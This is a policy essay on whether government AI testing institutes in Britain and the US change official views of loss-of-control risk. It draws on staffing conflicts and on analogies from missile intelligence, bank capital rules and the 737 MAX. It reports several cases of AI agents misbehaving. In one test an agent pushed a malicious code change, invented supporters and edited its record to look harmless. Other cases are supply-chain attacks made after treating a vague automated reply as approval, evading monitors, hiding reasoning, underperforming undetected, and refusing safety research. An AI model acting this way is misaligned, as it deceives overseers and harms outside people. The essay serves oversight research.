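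His replacement, Chris Fall, came from the non-profit MITRE rather than a developer, and had led the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned after three months, so his tenure is weak evidence of whether an outsider does the job better. His predecessor's departure may discourage other developer staff from applying, because it suggests that they could lose a government job in the first week over a former employer's quarrel with the President.

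### Britain's institute and the move to Anthropic

UK AISI has recruited openly from developers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously worked on governance at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind after earlier work at OpenAI. As with any such hiring, staff may go easier on former colleagues out of loyalty. The institute has found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is evidence that it isn't lenient in every case, but it could still have treated developers more mildly in unpublished findings.

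Elizabeth Kelly moved in the other direction, from government to a developer. She came to the American institute from the White House and was its first director when it reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025) and now leads Anthropic's work on beneficial uses of AI, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*. An official who hopes to work for a company might give it easier terms. The accounts of her career don't show that she discussed a job while in office or that the institute softened a finding. The institute's agreement with OpenAI is slight evidence against favoritism toward Anthropic.

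Others have also moved from government to AI developers. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to lead a team on its policy and internal governance, as Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reports. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, once advised a British prime minister on AI and science policy. Willison (2026) noticed this when Graham was due to meet the Commerce Department about the suspended models. Such moves give developers people who know how officials think, which could put a testing office at a disadvantage even if those people behaved impeccably in government.

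### Which way former insiders lean

Staff who come from a developer may remain sympathetic to it, which may affect what they think to question more than what they report. Someone who spent three years using a company's methods may regard them as normal and overlook a weakness that a newcomer would find odd. This is a form of cultural capture, and it can persist after staff sell their shares in the company.

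Former employees also know what to ask. One may know that her old company tests every model for escape attempts, so she would find it significant if a briefing left those tests out. She may also know which logs the company keeps and how often teams repeat a test until the model passes. A confidentiality agreement can stop her from explaining this to colleagues, but she can still ask the company for the right document.

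The third tendency is toward greater alarm. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that he believed AI could end humanity, and Gladstone also interviewed worried employees at the developers. People who take a pay cut to do safety work in government are probably more worried about loss of control than the colleagues they leave, and often more than the officials they join. Their concern may come from evidence the officials haven't seen, or from the views that led them into the field. An office staffed entirely by such people could overrate the danger even if it were financially independent of the companies.

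The same person may trust her old team, know its weak points and fear the technology, so an office can't tell from her employment record which way her judgments will lean. It can learn more by having a second reviewer score the same evidence without seeing her verdict, and by checking over time whether the two disagree more about her former employer's models than about others.

### Cooling-off periods, mixed teams and reserves

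Current law bars former officials from ever representing a company before the government on a specific matter they personally handled, and bars senior officials from lobbying their old office for a year after they leave. These rules limit only contact with the government, so an evaluator can join a developer the day after testing its model and advise it privately.

A longer cooling-off period would ban evaluators from working for any developer whose models they had tested until, say, a year after they left. An unpaid ban would deter the people an agency most needs from joining. Paying them half the federal salary limit for that year would cost about $100,000 each, so six departures a year would cost about $600,000, or 6 percent of CAISI's appropriation. A cooling-off period before someone joins is harder to justify, because developers release new models every few months, and after a year's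 wait much of the knowledge that made the person worth hiring would be out of date.

Teams that mix former insiders with people who have never worked for a developer can report more problems than either group would alone. In a hypothetical example, an insider finds 80 percent of the serious problems in a set of logs but plays down a quarter of them, so she reports 60 percent. An outsider independently finds 40 percent and reports them all. If the two work separately, the office learns of about 76 percent of the problems. If the insider must write down everything she notices, and the outsider can read her notes and report from them, it learns of about 88 percent. This gain depends on keeping the notes and giving the outsider a say in the final report.

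The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts with security clearances whom the government could call up in a crisis. It argues that federal hiring, which takes months, is too slow when days matter. It also recommends signing contracts in advance so that outside experts can start at once, and either broadening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act or passing a new law to cover people who work at companies. Under Memorandum 11, the personnel office must create a similar AI National Security Strategic Reserve.

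A reserve would work well for some of the crises the institute has in mind, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid. A developer's engineer could help restore the grid without judging her employer, unless its model had caused the attack. She would be a poor choice to investigate her own company after a loss of control, and the criminal statute would normally forbid her to, because it treats an employer's financial interests as the official's own. Engineers from a rival would know the technology, but their employer could profit from a harsh report and from any secrets they saw. For such an investigation, the reserve would need academics, non-profit researchers and former developer staff who had sold their shares, and the government would have to recruit and clear them before a crisis.

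## Three cases from other fields: missiles, banks and aircraft

An agency can ask better questions if it hires people who know a developer's methods, but it may still have to rely on the developer for the answers. Officials in other fields have also relied on sources with a stake in the outcome, and some later obtained their own evidence. American estimates of Soviet missiles, German bank supervision and the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX show when such evidence changed the official view.

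### Counting Soviet missiles

In 1957, a committee advising President Eisenhower produced an alarming estimate of Soviet missile strength. John F. Kennedy later campaigned on a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The US Air Force gave the highest estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles, and it stood to gain from them because it would operate many of the weapons the United States bought in response. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, so they had a reason to prefer lower figures.

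The government had some evidence of its own from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956. After one early flight, analysts counted the bombers at a single base and assumed that other bases had similar numbers, but the whole fleet was at that one base. By 1960, later flights had shown that a feared Soviet lead in bombers did not exist.

The U-2 did much less to settle the argument about missiles. The flights ended in May 1960, after Soviet forces shot down one of the planes. That August the intelligence agencies still could not positively identify an operational launching site for intercontinental missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a declassified estimate. The Army's intelligence chief thought that the failure to find one was evidence, and that colleagues who set it aside were overestimating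 the threat. The agencies relied partly on general arguments about Soviet strategy and production methods. They also tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions to be useful.

Less than three weeks after the agencies approved that estimate, the United States launched the first Corona satellite to photograph the Soviet Union and return its film to Earth. By May 1961 the CIA had cut its figure for mid-1961 from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100, according to its *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). A later memo, also published by the Office of the Historian, called even that reduced range "probably too high". On September 21 the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25, according to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range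 Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Censors removed the passages on how the agencies got the new evidence, but historians generally credit Corona.

| Soviet intercontinental missile launchers | CIA | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961, as forecast in 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| Mid-1961, as estimated in September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |
| Mid-1963, as forecast in 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
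| Mid-1963, as forecast in September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | 75–125 |

The Air Force had forecast at least eight times as many launchers as the agencies now thought existed. It dissented from the new estimate, but it had cut its figure for mid-1961 by three-quarters. The Air Force's interest in buying missiles cannot explain the whole error, because the CIA did not buy missiles and its forecast was also at least six times too high. With little direct evidence, every agency had overestimated, and the armed services' interests probably help to explain why some overestimated more than others.

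After the new evidence, the agencies kept their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe, and became more confident in it. They also knew roughly how much they had not seen. They thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put intercontinental missiles, and their upper figure of 25 launchers allowed for any they had missed.

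Frontier AI differs from this case in two ways. The Air Force did not control the Soviet missiles, so analysts could use satellite photographs to check its claims without its help, whereas an AI developer both holds the evidence about its models and interprets it for officials. Analysts could also mark on a map the areas they had not photographed, but an agency has no comparable map of a developer's training runs.

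### Banks that rate their own risks

Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors. Under rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, large banks could use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank needed for that loan.

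Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) tested whether banks' estimates were accurate in *The limits of model-based regulation*. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose the new approach, and those banks made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the banks' models one group of loans at a time, so for several years these banks had some loans under the new approach and some under the old one. They estimated default risk for both, but the estimates affected how much capital they had to hold only under the new approach.

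The researchers could therefore compare two banks lending to the same firm in the same year, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default. The bank whose estimate affected its capital reported a risk 22 to 29 percent lower. If the other bank put the risk at 1 percent, this one would typically report 0.71 to 0.78 percent.

From 2008 to 2012, banks' default estimates under the new rules were below the actual default rate every year. Estimates that did not affect capital closely matched defaults in the first year and were slightly too high afterwards. The gap under the new rules was widest among the loans that banks rated safest. For the safest quarter, banks reported an average risk of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of borrowers defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 percent) more capital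 for the unsecured part of these loans if the rules had used actual default rates.

These results do not prove that the banks lied. A bank with an unusually optimistic view of a firm is more likely to win its business, so new loans could carry low estimates even if every bank was honest. But underreporting was worse at banks with less capital to spare, and banks charged higher interest on loans under the new rules, which suggests that they knew the risks. The interest evidence is weaker because it covers only a small share of the loans. The researchers describe the banks as exploiting their discretion, not as committing outright fraud.

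German supervisors had ample access to banks' models. They inspected each model before approving it and required the bank to have used it internally for at least three years. Banks then had to check their models every year against actual defaults. The researchers got their main data from a register of large loans kept by Germany's central bank, so officials already had much of the evidence that exposed the problem.

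Behn and colleagues suggest that supervisors missed the bias because they checked hundreds of models one at a time, which left too few loans in each check to reveal a pattern. The bias was mainly in new loans, and the banks had not suddenly cut their estimates for existing loans, which might have attracted attention. The researchers do not rule out regulatory capture, but their evidence also fits supervisors who were outmatched.

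Outside checks may have helped. The underreporting was weaker for the few firms that also had a rating from an outside agency, which would have made a low estimate easier to spot. In 2013 the European Central Bank reviewed 25 German banks, which then had to set aside about €3 billion more for losses on corporate loans. Banks that relied more on their own models tended to need larger increases, but with only 25 banks the pattern could be due to chance. In *Supranational Supervision* (2022), Haselmann, Singla and Vig found that banks had to increase their capital when a European supervisor took over from national ones. A more distant supervisor may be stricter, but requiring more capital does not by itself show that the supervisor understood the risks better.

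The bank study suggests a problem for any rule that sets a developer's duties according to its own estimate of the risk of loss of control. Reasonable estimates could become biased once they determined how much oversight the developer faced. Having governments write the tests would not fully solve this. Behn and colleagues doubt that supervisors' models would have stayed accurate, because banks would have changed their behavior to suit those models.

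Errors in AI developers' risk estimates would be harder to find than errors in banks' estimates. The study covered nearly 238,000 observations of loans under the new rules, and each borrower either defaulted within a year or did not. An AI model that never escapes control in a year might be safe, or it might not have had the chance to escape. Officials would need many comparable models and a reliable record of their failures before they could tell that a risk a developer put at 1 percent should have been 3 percent.

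### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees carry out some of the checks on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the agency does not have to hire a specialist for every part of every design. But the manufacturer still pays them, which ties them to it more closely than a former employee of an AI company is tied to that company after selling her shares.

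The 737 MAX was the 12th version of an aircraft that the FAA had certified decades earlier. The agency approved the first MAX model through an amended certificate on March 8, 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). In October 2018 a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Less than five months later an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157.

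The House committee investigated for 18 months. In its final report of September 2020, the Democratic majority's staff found that Boeing had withheld "crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots in several critical instances, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Boeing had also concealed from pilots the existence of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically and did so in both crashes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors, including a culture of concealment and conflicted representation, which means that Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had divided loyalties. The staff also blamed pressure to keep production on schedule.

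The committee's investigators faulted Boeing for its silence, but they also faulted the FAA. The committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), quotes the staff's finding of "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, and it relied partly on whistleblowers, who may have had grievances against Boeing. But Boeing did not choose the witnesses, so the investigators could hear from employees whose concerns management might not have passed on.

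The FAA had more power over Boeing than any American agency has over an AI developer's decision to release a model, because an airliner cannot carry passengers without the FAA's approval. That power did not help when the agency lacked important facts about the MAX. After the first crash, the FAA had evidence that Boeing did not control, but the MAX was still carrying passengers when the second crash happened.

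The White House accord also relies on people whom the company pays. But an airliner crash is impossible to hide, unlike a model's attempt to escape its limits. Boeing also knew about the software it concealed from pilots and could have disclosed it, whereas an AI developer may not know how a new model will behave.

### When checking changed the official view

Independent evidence changed official estimates most clearly when officials could count something, the interested party did not control their access to it, and someone who saw the result had the power to act on it.

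All three conditions held for Soviet missiles in September 1961. Analysts could count launch sites in satellite photographs, which the government could take without anyone's permission. The Air Force could record its dissent but could not stop the other agencies from issuing the new estimate. However, the documents show only that the official figure changed, and a government can accept a lower estimate and still buy the weapons.

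The German supervisors had countable evidence, legal access and the power to demand better models, yet they missed the pattern because none of them combined the counts. Academics later did, but they could not order a bank to raise capital. The FAA had the power to act but relied partly on Boeing's employees for access. The House investigation bypassed those employees, though only after 346 people had died.

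An agency can count some AI failures, such as break-ins or attempts to reach a forbidden server, if it can get the records. But any estimate of the chance that a more capable model will escape control next year is a forecast, and counting does not make forecasts reliable. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American analysts in the 1960s, who had exaggerated the missile gap, tended to underestimate how many missiles the Soviets would deploy, and their forecasts got worse the further ahead they looked. They had not foreseen how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to match the United States.

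The bank study suggests a check that doesn't require a forecast. An agency could give several developers the same records of an agent's behavior, with the maker's name removed, and ask each to rate how serious the behavior was. If a developer consistently rated its own agents' behavior as less serious than its rivals did, officials would know to discount its other assessments. The agency would still need records that the agent's developer had not selected, and rivals might recognize one another's agents or exaggerate their faults.

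These cases are not a fair sample, because investigators documented them only after someone found the error. Officials may have relied on interested sources in many other cases where the source was right or nobody ever checked. Checking can also make officials either more or less worried. Satellites made Soviet intercontinental missiles look less threatening, while default records made German bank loans look riskier.

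## Does independent capacity change official views of loss of control?

Satellites gave American officials a new count of Soviet missiles to replace the estimate behind the supposed missile gap. Britain has come closest to building a similar independent check on frontier AI. UK AISI has the staff, the money and usually the access to run its own tests. If technical capacity makes a government take loss of control more seriously, the effect should be easiest to see in Britain.

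Independent capacity could matter in four ways. Testers could find behavior that a developer missed or did not publish. Their results could correct a developer's estimate of how dangerous its model is. The results could draw ministers' attention to loss of control when they had been thinking mainly about hackers. The results could also change a decision. In 2026 these effects are hard to separate from those of the year's public incidents, which would have worried ministers even if Britain had no testers.

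### From reassuring results to the July incident

Until the summer of 2026, UK AISI's published results on control were fairly reassuring. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the institute's December 2025 review of two years of testing found early signs of skills linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior.

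The institute also tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It confirmed no case of sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to engage with safety research. Refusals are much easier to notice than sabotage, but they would still be a problem for a company that wanted its models to help make later ones safer.

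In late July 2026 the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for measuring hacking skill. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total, and each agent had to break in and find a hidden piece of data. To measure the most each model could do, the testers left the agents' internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity.

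UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, invented several people to argue for it, and, when someone challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change. Staff stopped every run within about an hour, then reviewed all 122 and found 19 unsanctioned actions.

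| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs behind these figures influenced one another, so counting them as separate trials overstates the evidence. The figures do not mean that Mythos 5 would misbehave in a fifth of new runs. Most of its actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's run involved a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

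The testers had also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could not finish the task without going beyond it. The testers had also not told the agents how they could use the internet. But some agents went beyond the task even with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain what happened.

The institute did find something the developers had not told anyone about. OpenAI learned of its model's part from UK AISI on August 3, whereas in the Medicare case the developer had told the government. The attempts to deceive real people were new to the testers, but they already knew of agents attacking outside systems, because OpenAI had admitted a week before the discovery that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. A private firm could also have made this kind of discovery. On July 29, Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, told the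 company that its models had exploited a real website during a badly configured test.

Independent testing also added to the danger here. Agents under a government's supervision pursued real people on the open internet for up to three days before anyone noticed. The institute admits it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough. It has since promised real-time monitoring and tighter network controls, and it plans to have METR, the non-profit that studied the Hugging Face attack, review the incident.

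### How the Astra test compares with OpenAI's account

UK AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behavior before the model's public release in September. The cyber classifiers were off, but the test ran in a simulation, so no live systems were at risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack on outside software in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will install.

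The testers then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking for permission is a good sign, but it gives little protection if the agent treats a vague answer as approval.

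OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, described the same model differently. It called Astra "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

Both results can be right. Suppose a company gives each model 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are difficult hacking exercises. The older model misbehaves in 1 percent of the ordinary tasks and 6 percent of the exercises, or 105 times in total. The newer one misbehaves in 0.4 percent of the ordinary tasks and 29 percent of the exercises, or about 69 times. An official who read only the totals would think the problem was shrinking, even though the newer model is nearly five times as likely to misbehave in the exercises, where the harm could be greatest. Only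 the 6 and 29 percent figures come from the tests, and the rest are invented.

UK AISI's result was therefore a useful correction, but the institute did not publish its own account until September 28, more than three weeks after the launch. OpenAI's system card, the long document reporting tests of the model, had already included independent tests that match the institute's in their details. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the shorter launch announcement left these findings out. OpenAI did not hide the problem, since a careful reader could have learned of it from the company in early September, but the way it presented the model would have led most readers to expect better behavior.

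OpenAI also volunteered unfavorable findings about Astra that outsiders would have struggled to make. It reported that the model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could also sometimes evade its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. A developer with good records can tell officials things that their own testers would miss, if it chooses to disclose them.

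The American unit, then called CAISI, has made similar discoveries on a smaller scale. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using, so they concerned misuse rather than an agent acting on its own.

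### Hacking skill, and a forecast that failed

Like the American hacking benchmark, the institute's cyber ranges show whether a model could get past defenses, not whether it would try.

| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Anthropic's Mythos reportedly completed 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Mythos reportedly completed about 3 of 10 attempts, the first success by any frontier model |
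| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 attempts, GPT-6 Astra every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol none |

The Mythos figures date from May and come second-hand, from Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*. The Zero Energy results, published on December 1, are firmer. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Given only an objective, the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. Agents had not done this on any earlier range.

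Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first attempt. An official who relied on this forecast, from one of the world's best-equipped testing bodies, would have been too relaxed. But the institute could show within days of the attempt that its forecast was wrong, which an agency without a cyber range could not have done.

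The result needs some discounting because the network had no security staff watching it, its software was missing recent patches, and some Windows protections were off. A router fault also let the models reach protected systems more easily than the designers intended. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it measured.

### Why testing for loss of control is harder than testing skill

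Some dangerous tendencies may be rare. If a model went badly out of bounds once in every 1,000 runs, an institute that ran it 122 times, the total in the July exercise, would have an 89 percent chance of never seeing it happen. The institute would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If each run took as long and cost as much as the median Zero Energy run, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take 19 days with 100 running at a time. Testing one model in one scenario would then use up most of the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows the American government.

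A model may also behave differently because it notices that it is in a test. UK AISI calls this the main limitation of its Astra result. The model may act more recklessly if it thinks the victims are fictional, or more carefully if it thinks people are watching. The July incident happened on the real internet, but even there the institute could not tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to underperform on purpose in an evaluation, could do so without detection. If a model ever did this unprompted, officials could learn very little from a low score.

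Tests built from past incidents can find only similar failures. The institute called spotting "novel failures that have not occurred in prior models" an urgent and open technical question. In July, AISI researchers reported cheating in all of their cyber capability evaluations. They separately described early lessons from testing the monitors that AI companies use internally. This testing matters for loss of control because developers rely on those monitors to catch agents that misbehave. No agency could test them without the companies' permission.

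Permission to test new models became less certain in the autumn. On September 1, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to UK AISI for testing, though it had reportedly given the model to similar American organizations. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Later that month, reports said that OpenAI and Anthropic would not give the institute their new models (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI did later supply an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

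Mythos 5.1 was absent from the institute's tests about a month after the institute had blamed an Anthropic model for 17 of the 19 actions in July. Anthropic gave no explanation at the time. The timing is consistent with a company avoiding a harsh tester, but equally with caution after June, when the American government suspended foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Whatever the reason, Britain could not replace the missing evidence with more money or staff.

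In the United States, the limit comes partly from the rules, because a test like the one that produced the 29.2 percent figure would not affect whether a model counted as "covered". The Congressional Research Service warns that coverage could have gaps if the criteria are too narrow, major developers stay out, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

### What officials wrote before and after

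| When | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | UK AISI reports no harmful or spontaneous behavior in the models it tested | The AI Action Plan recommends research on control |
| April to June 2026 | Ministers warn businesses about AI-enabled hacking | Executive Order 14409 sets up a review of hacking skill, and Memorandum 11 tells agencies to adopt controllable systems |
| September 2026 | The Prime Minister speaks of risks to national security | Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president |
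| October and November 2026 | The Prime Minister says humans must always retain control over AI | Three agencies define control incidents, and the Super Intelligence Force commissions a report that covers model control |

The British texts changed more. In April the technology secretary and the minister for the Cabinet Office wrote to business leaders, saying AI was learning to do hacking work that had once required rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). The danger they described came from criminals. In September a member of parliament asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about Anthropic's decision to withhold a model, and Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it might also help keep the country safer (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*).

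On November 30 Burnham told a committee of senior legislators that the world was at a tipping point. He read from a letter he had received the day before from UK AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

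The letter is the best evidence that a government's own experts influenced how its leader described loss of control. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* attributes the Prime Minister's comments to the institute's research, and TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that he had seen the Zero Energy results before he spoke. He could have learned from an incident that one agent had gone wrong, but not how confident to be about safety techniques in general. His officials needed technical staff to give him that judgment and explain how uncertain it was.

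But several other things happened in the same week. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on November 28, the day before he received the letter. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, had just been disrupted by an attack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on November 30 itself, Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Burnham told the committee that his intervention had come from conversations with the companies, UK AISI and other leaders, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

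His account is probably honest, but he had a reason to credit the institute, since it is a British body that supports his claim to lead other countries on AI. The timing is also evidence against the idea that capacity alone changed his mind. UK AISI published its findings on the July incident before he gave his milder answer in September. If the institute's evidence had been enough on its own, his language should have changed sooner.

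The letter also drew on evidence that only developers have. The directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating development. Testing a finished model cannot show how much of a company's research its models are doing. Liam Byrne, the legislator who questioned Burnham, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted a lot of an outside evaluator's evidence on a related subject. An institute with excellent testers may therefore still rely on companies for the most important part of its warning.

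American official documents changed less steadily. President Biden's 2023 order had already mentioned loss of control. Memorandum 11 mentioned it again in June, before the public knew about the summer's incidents, but only as a condition for buying AI. The main change came in October.

The report that the Super Intelligence Force commissioned that month from the President's science advisers will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", according to Stan. The first two topics concern dangers caused by people. The third could cover agents that exceed their instructions, or mainly which company is legally responsible when something goes wrong.

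The report will also show where American officials get their knowledge. Science advisers do not usually run frontier models, so they will need evidence from CAISI, the NSA or the developers. If they use CAISI's unpublished results or logs from control incidents, government capacity will have shaped the official view. If they rely on company presentations, the report's conclusions about control could still be sensible, but they would not be evidence that government capacity changed the official view.

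### Which decisions changed

The clearest case of a government test changing what an agency told the public concerns hacking. On the day UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organizations to reassess their defenses and to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, linked this to the test and called the result a significant step up, but said it did not prove that AI could break into any hardened organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026). He said that only the urgency of his advice was new.

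Burnham's decisions about control were broader and less binding. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair and a plan for the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. UK AISI will first publish details of proposed standards. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, but he did not announce a legal duty to hand over a model or report a control incident. The November letter cannot be the reason for the extra £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and protecting public services, because the Budget had already promised it.

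One of Burnham's four principles was that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risk, perhaps by working inside the companies. Amodei had proposed this in September, and Byrne's committee had recommended similar principles two weeks before the announcement. The institute's evidence may have persuaded Burnham that the matter was urgent, but others had already proposed much of what he announced.

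The developers' decisions offer little better evidence. OpenAI released Astra after UK AISI's test. It also added monitoring for misaligned behavior wherever the model can operate tools, and strengthened its cyber safeguards. These steps are consistent with a response to the institute's result, but OpenAI's overview does not credit the institute for them, and the company had its own reasons to take them after the summer. OpenAI attributes its rating of Astra as "Critical" in hacking to its own investigation (OpenAI).

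In the United States, government testers appear to have changed one outcome, when CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's first repairs to its suspended models inadequate. Those repairs addressed misuse, not loss of control.

### Capacity, incidents or the wish to lead

The evidence that independent capacity changes official views is strongest in Britain. Its testers found deceptive behavior that developers had not reported, showed that a problem was worsening in one setting although this was not visible in OpenAI's average, and supplied the sentence the Prime Minister quoted. UK AISI's evidence changed from no harmful behavior in 2025 to attempts to deceive real people in 2026, which could explain why the institute existed for three years without changing official views. Because it published the reassuring 2025 result, it is unlikely to have been trying to frighten ministers for the sake of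 its budget.

Incidents explain the American and Australian records better than independent capacity does. The US government gave more attention to loss of control between June and October 2026, while its testing office was losing independence and publishing less. The three agencies' guidance on control incidents and the science advisers' report both followed the summer's break-ins. The testing office co-wrote the guidance, so its expertise shaped the response even if it did not prompt it. Australia had much less testing capacity than Britain and learned of the Medicare breach by email from OpenAI, yet its government has accepted plans to legally require companies to report misaligned behavior. Britain has the strongest testers of the three countries but has announced the least binding rules for developers.

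That comparison has weaknesses. Australia had suffered a break-in, and its government could act without worrying about a large frontier AI industry at home. Britain already had a cyber security bill in progress and chose to work through the G20. Three countries are also too few to separate the effect of capacity from that of their other differences. Even so, the three cases count against the idea that a government needs strong testers before it will act.

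The wish to lead may shape governments' views more than public incidents or access to frontier models. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's priority of winning the race against China. By September Trump had the same public incidents to consider as Burnham, and American companies had given his officials far more direct access to frontier models, but he still dismissed international guardrails. Ambition also helps to explain Britain's choice, since it has little frontier computing power but can compete to lead on safety because it has a respected testing institute. Burnham was also joining other leaders. By late September heads of state had issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), a statement from the Future of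 Life Institute, a campaign group.

Ambition cannot explain everything either. In October, the task force of a president who had promised never to stifle AI was commissioning work on model control and demanding early notice of incidents. A wish to beat China does not explain why the task force's first case was the Anthropic test model's visa applications.
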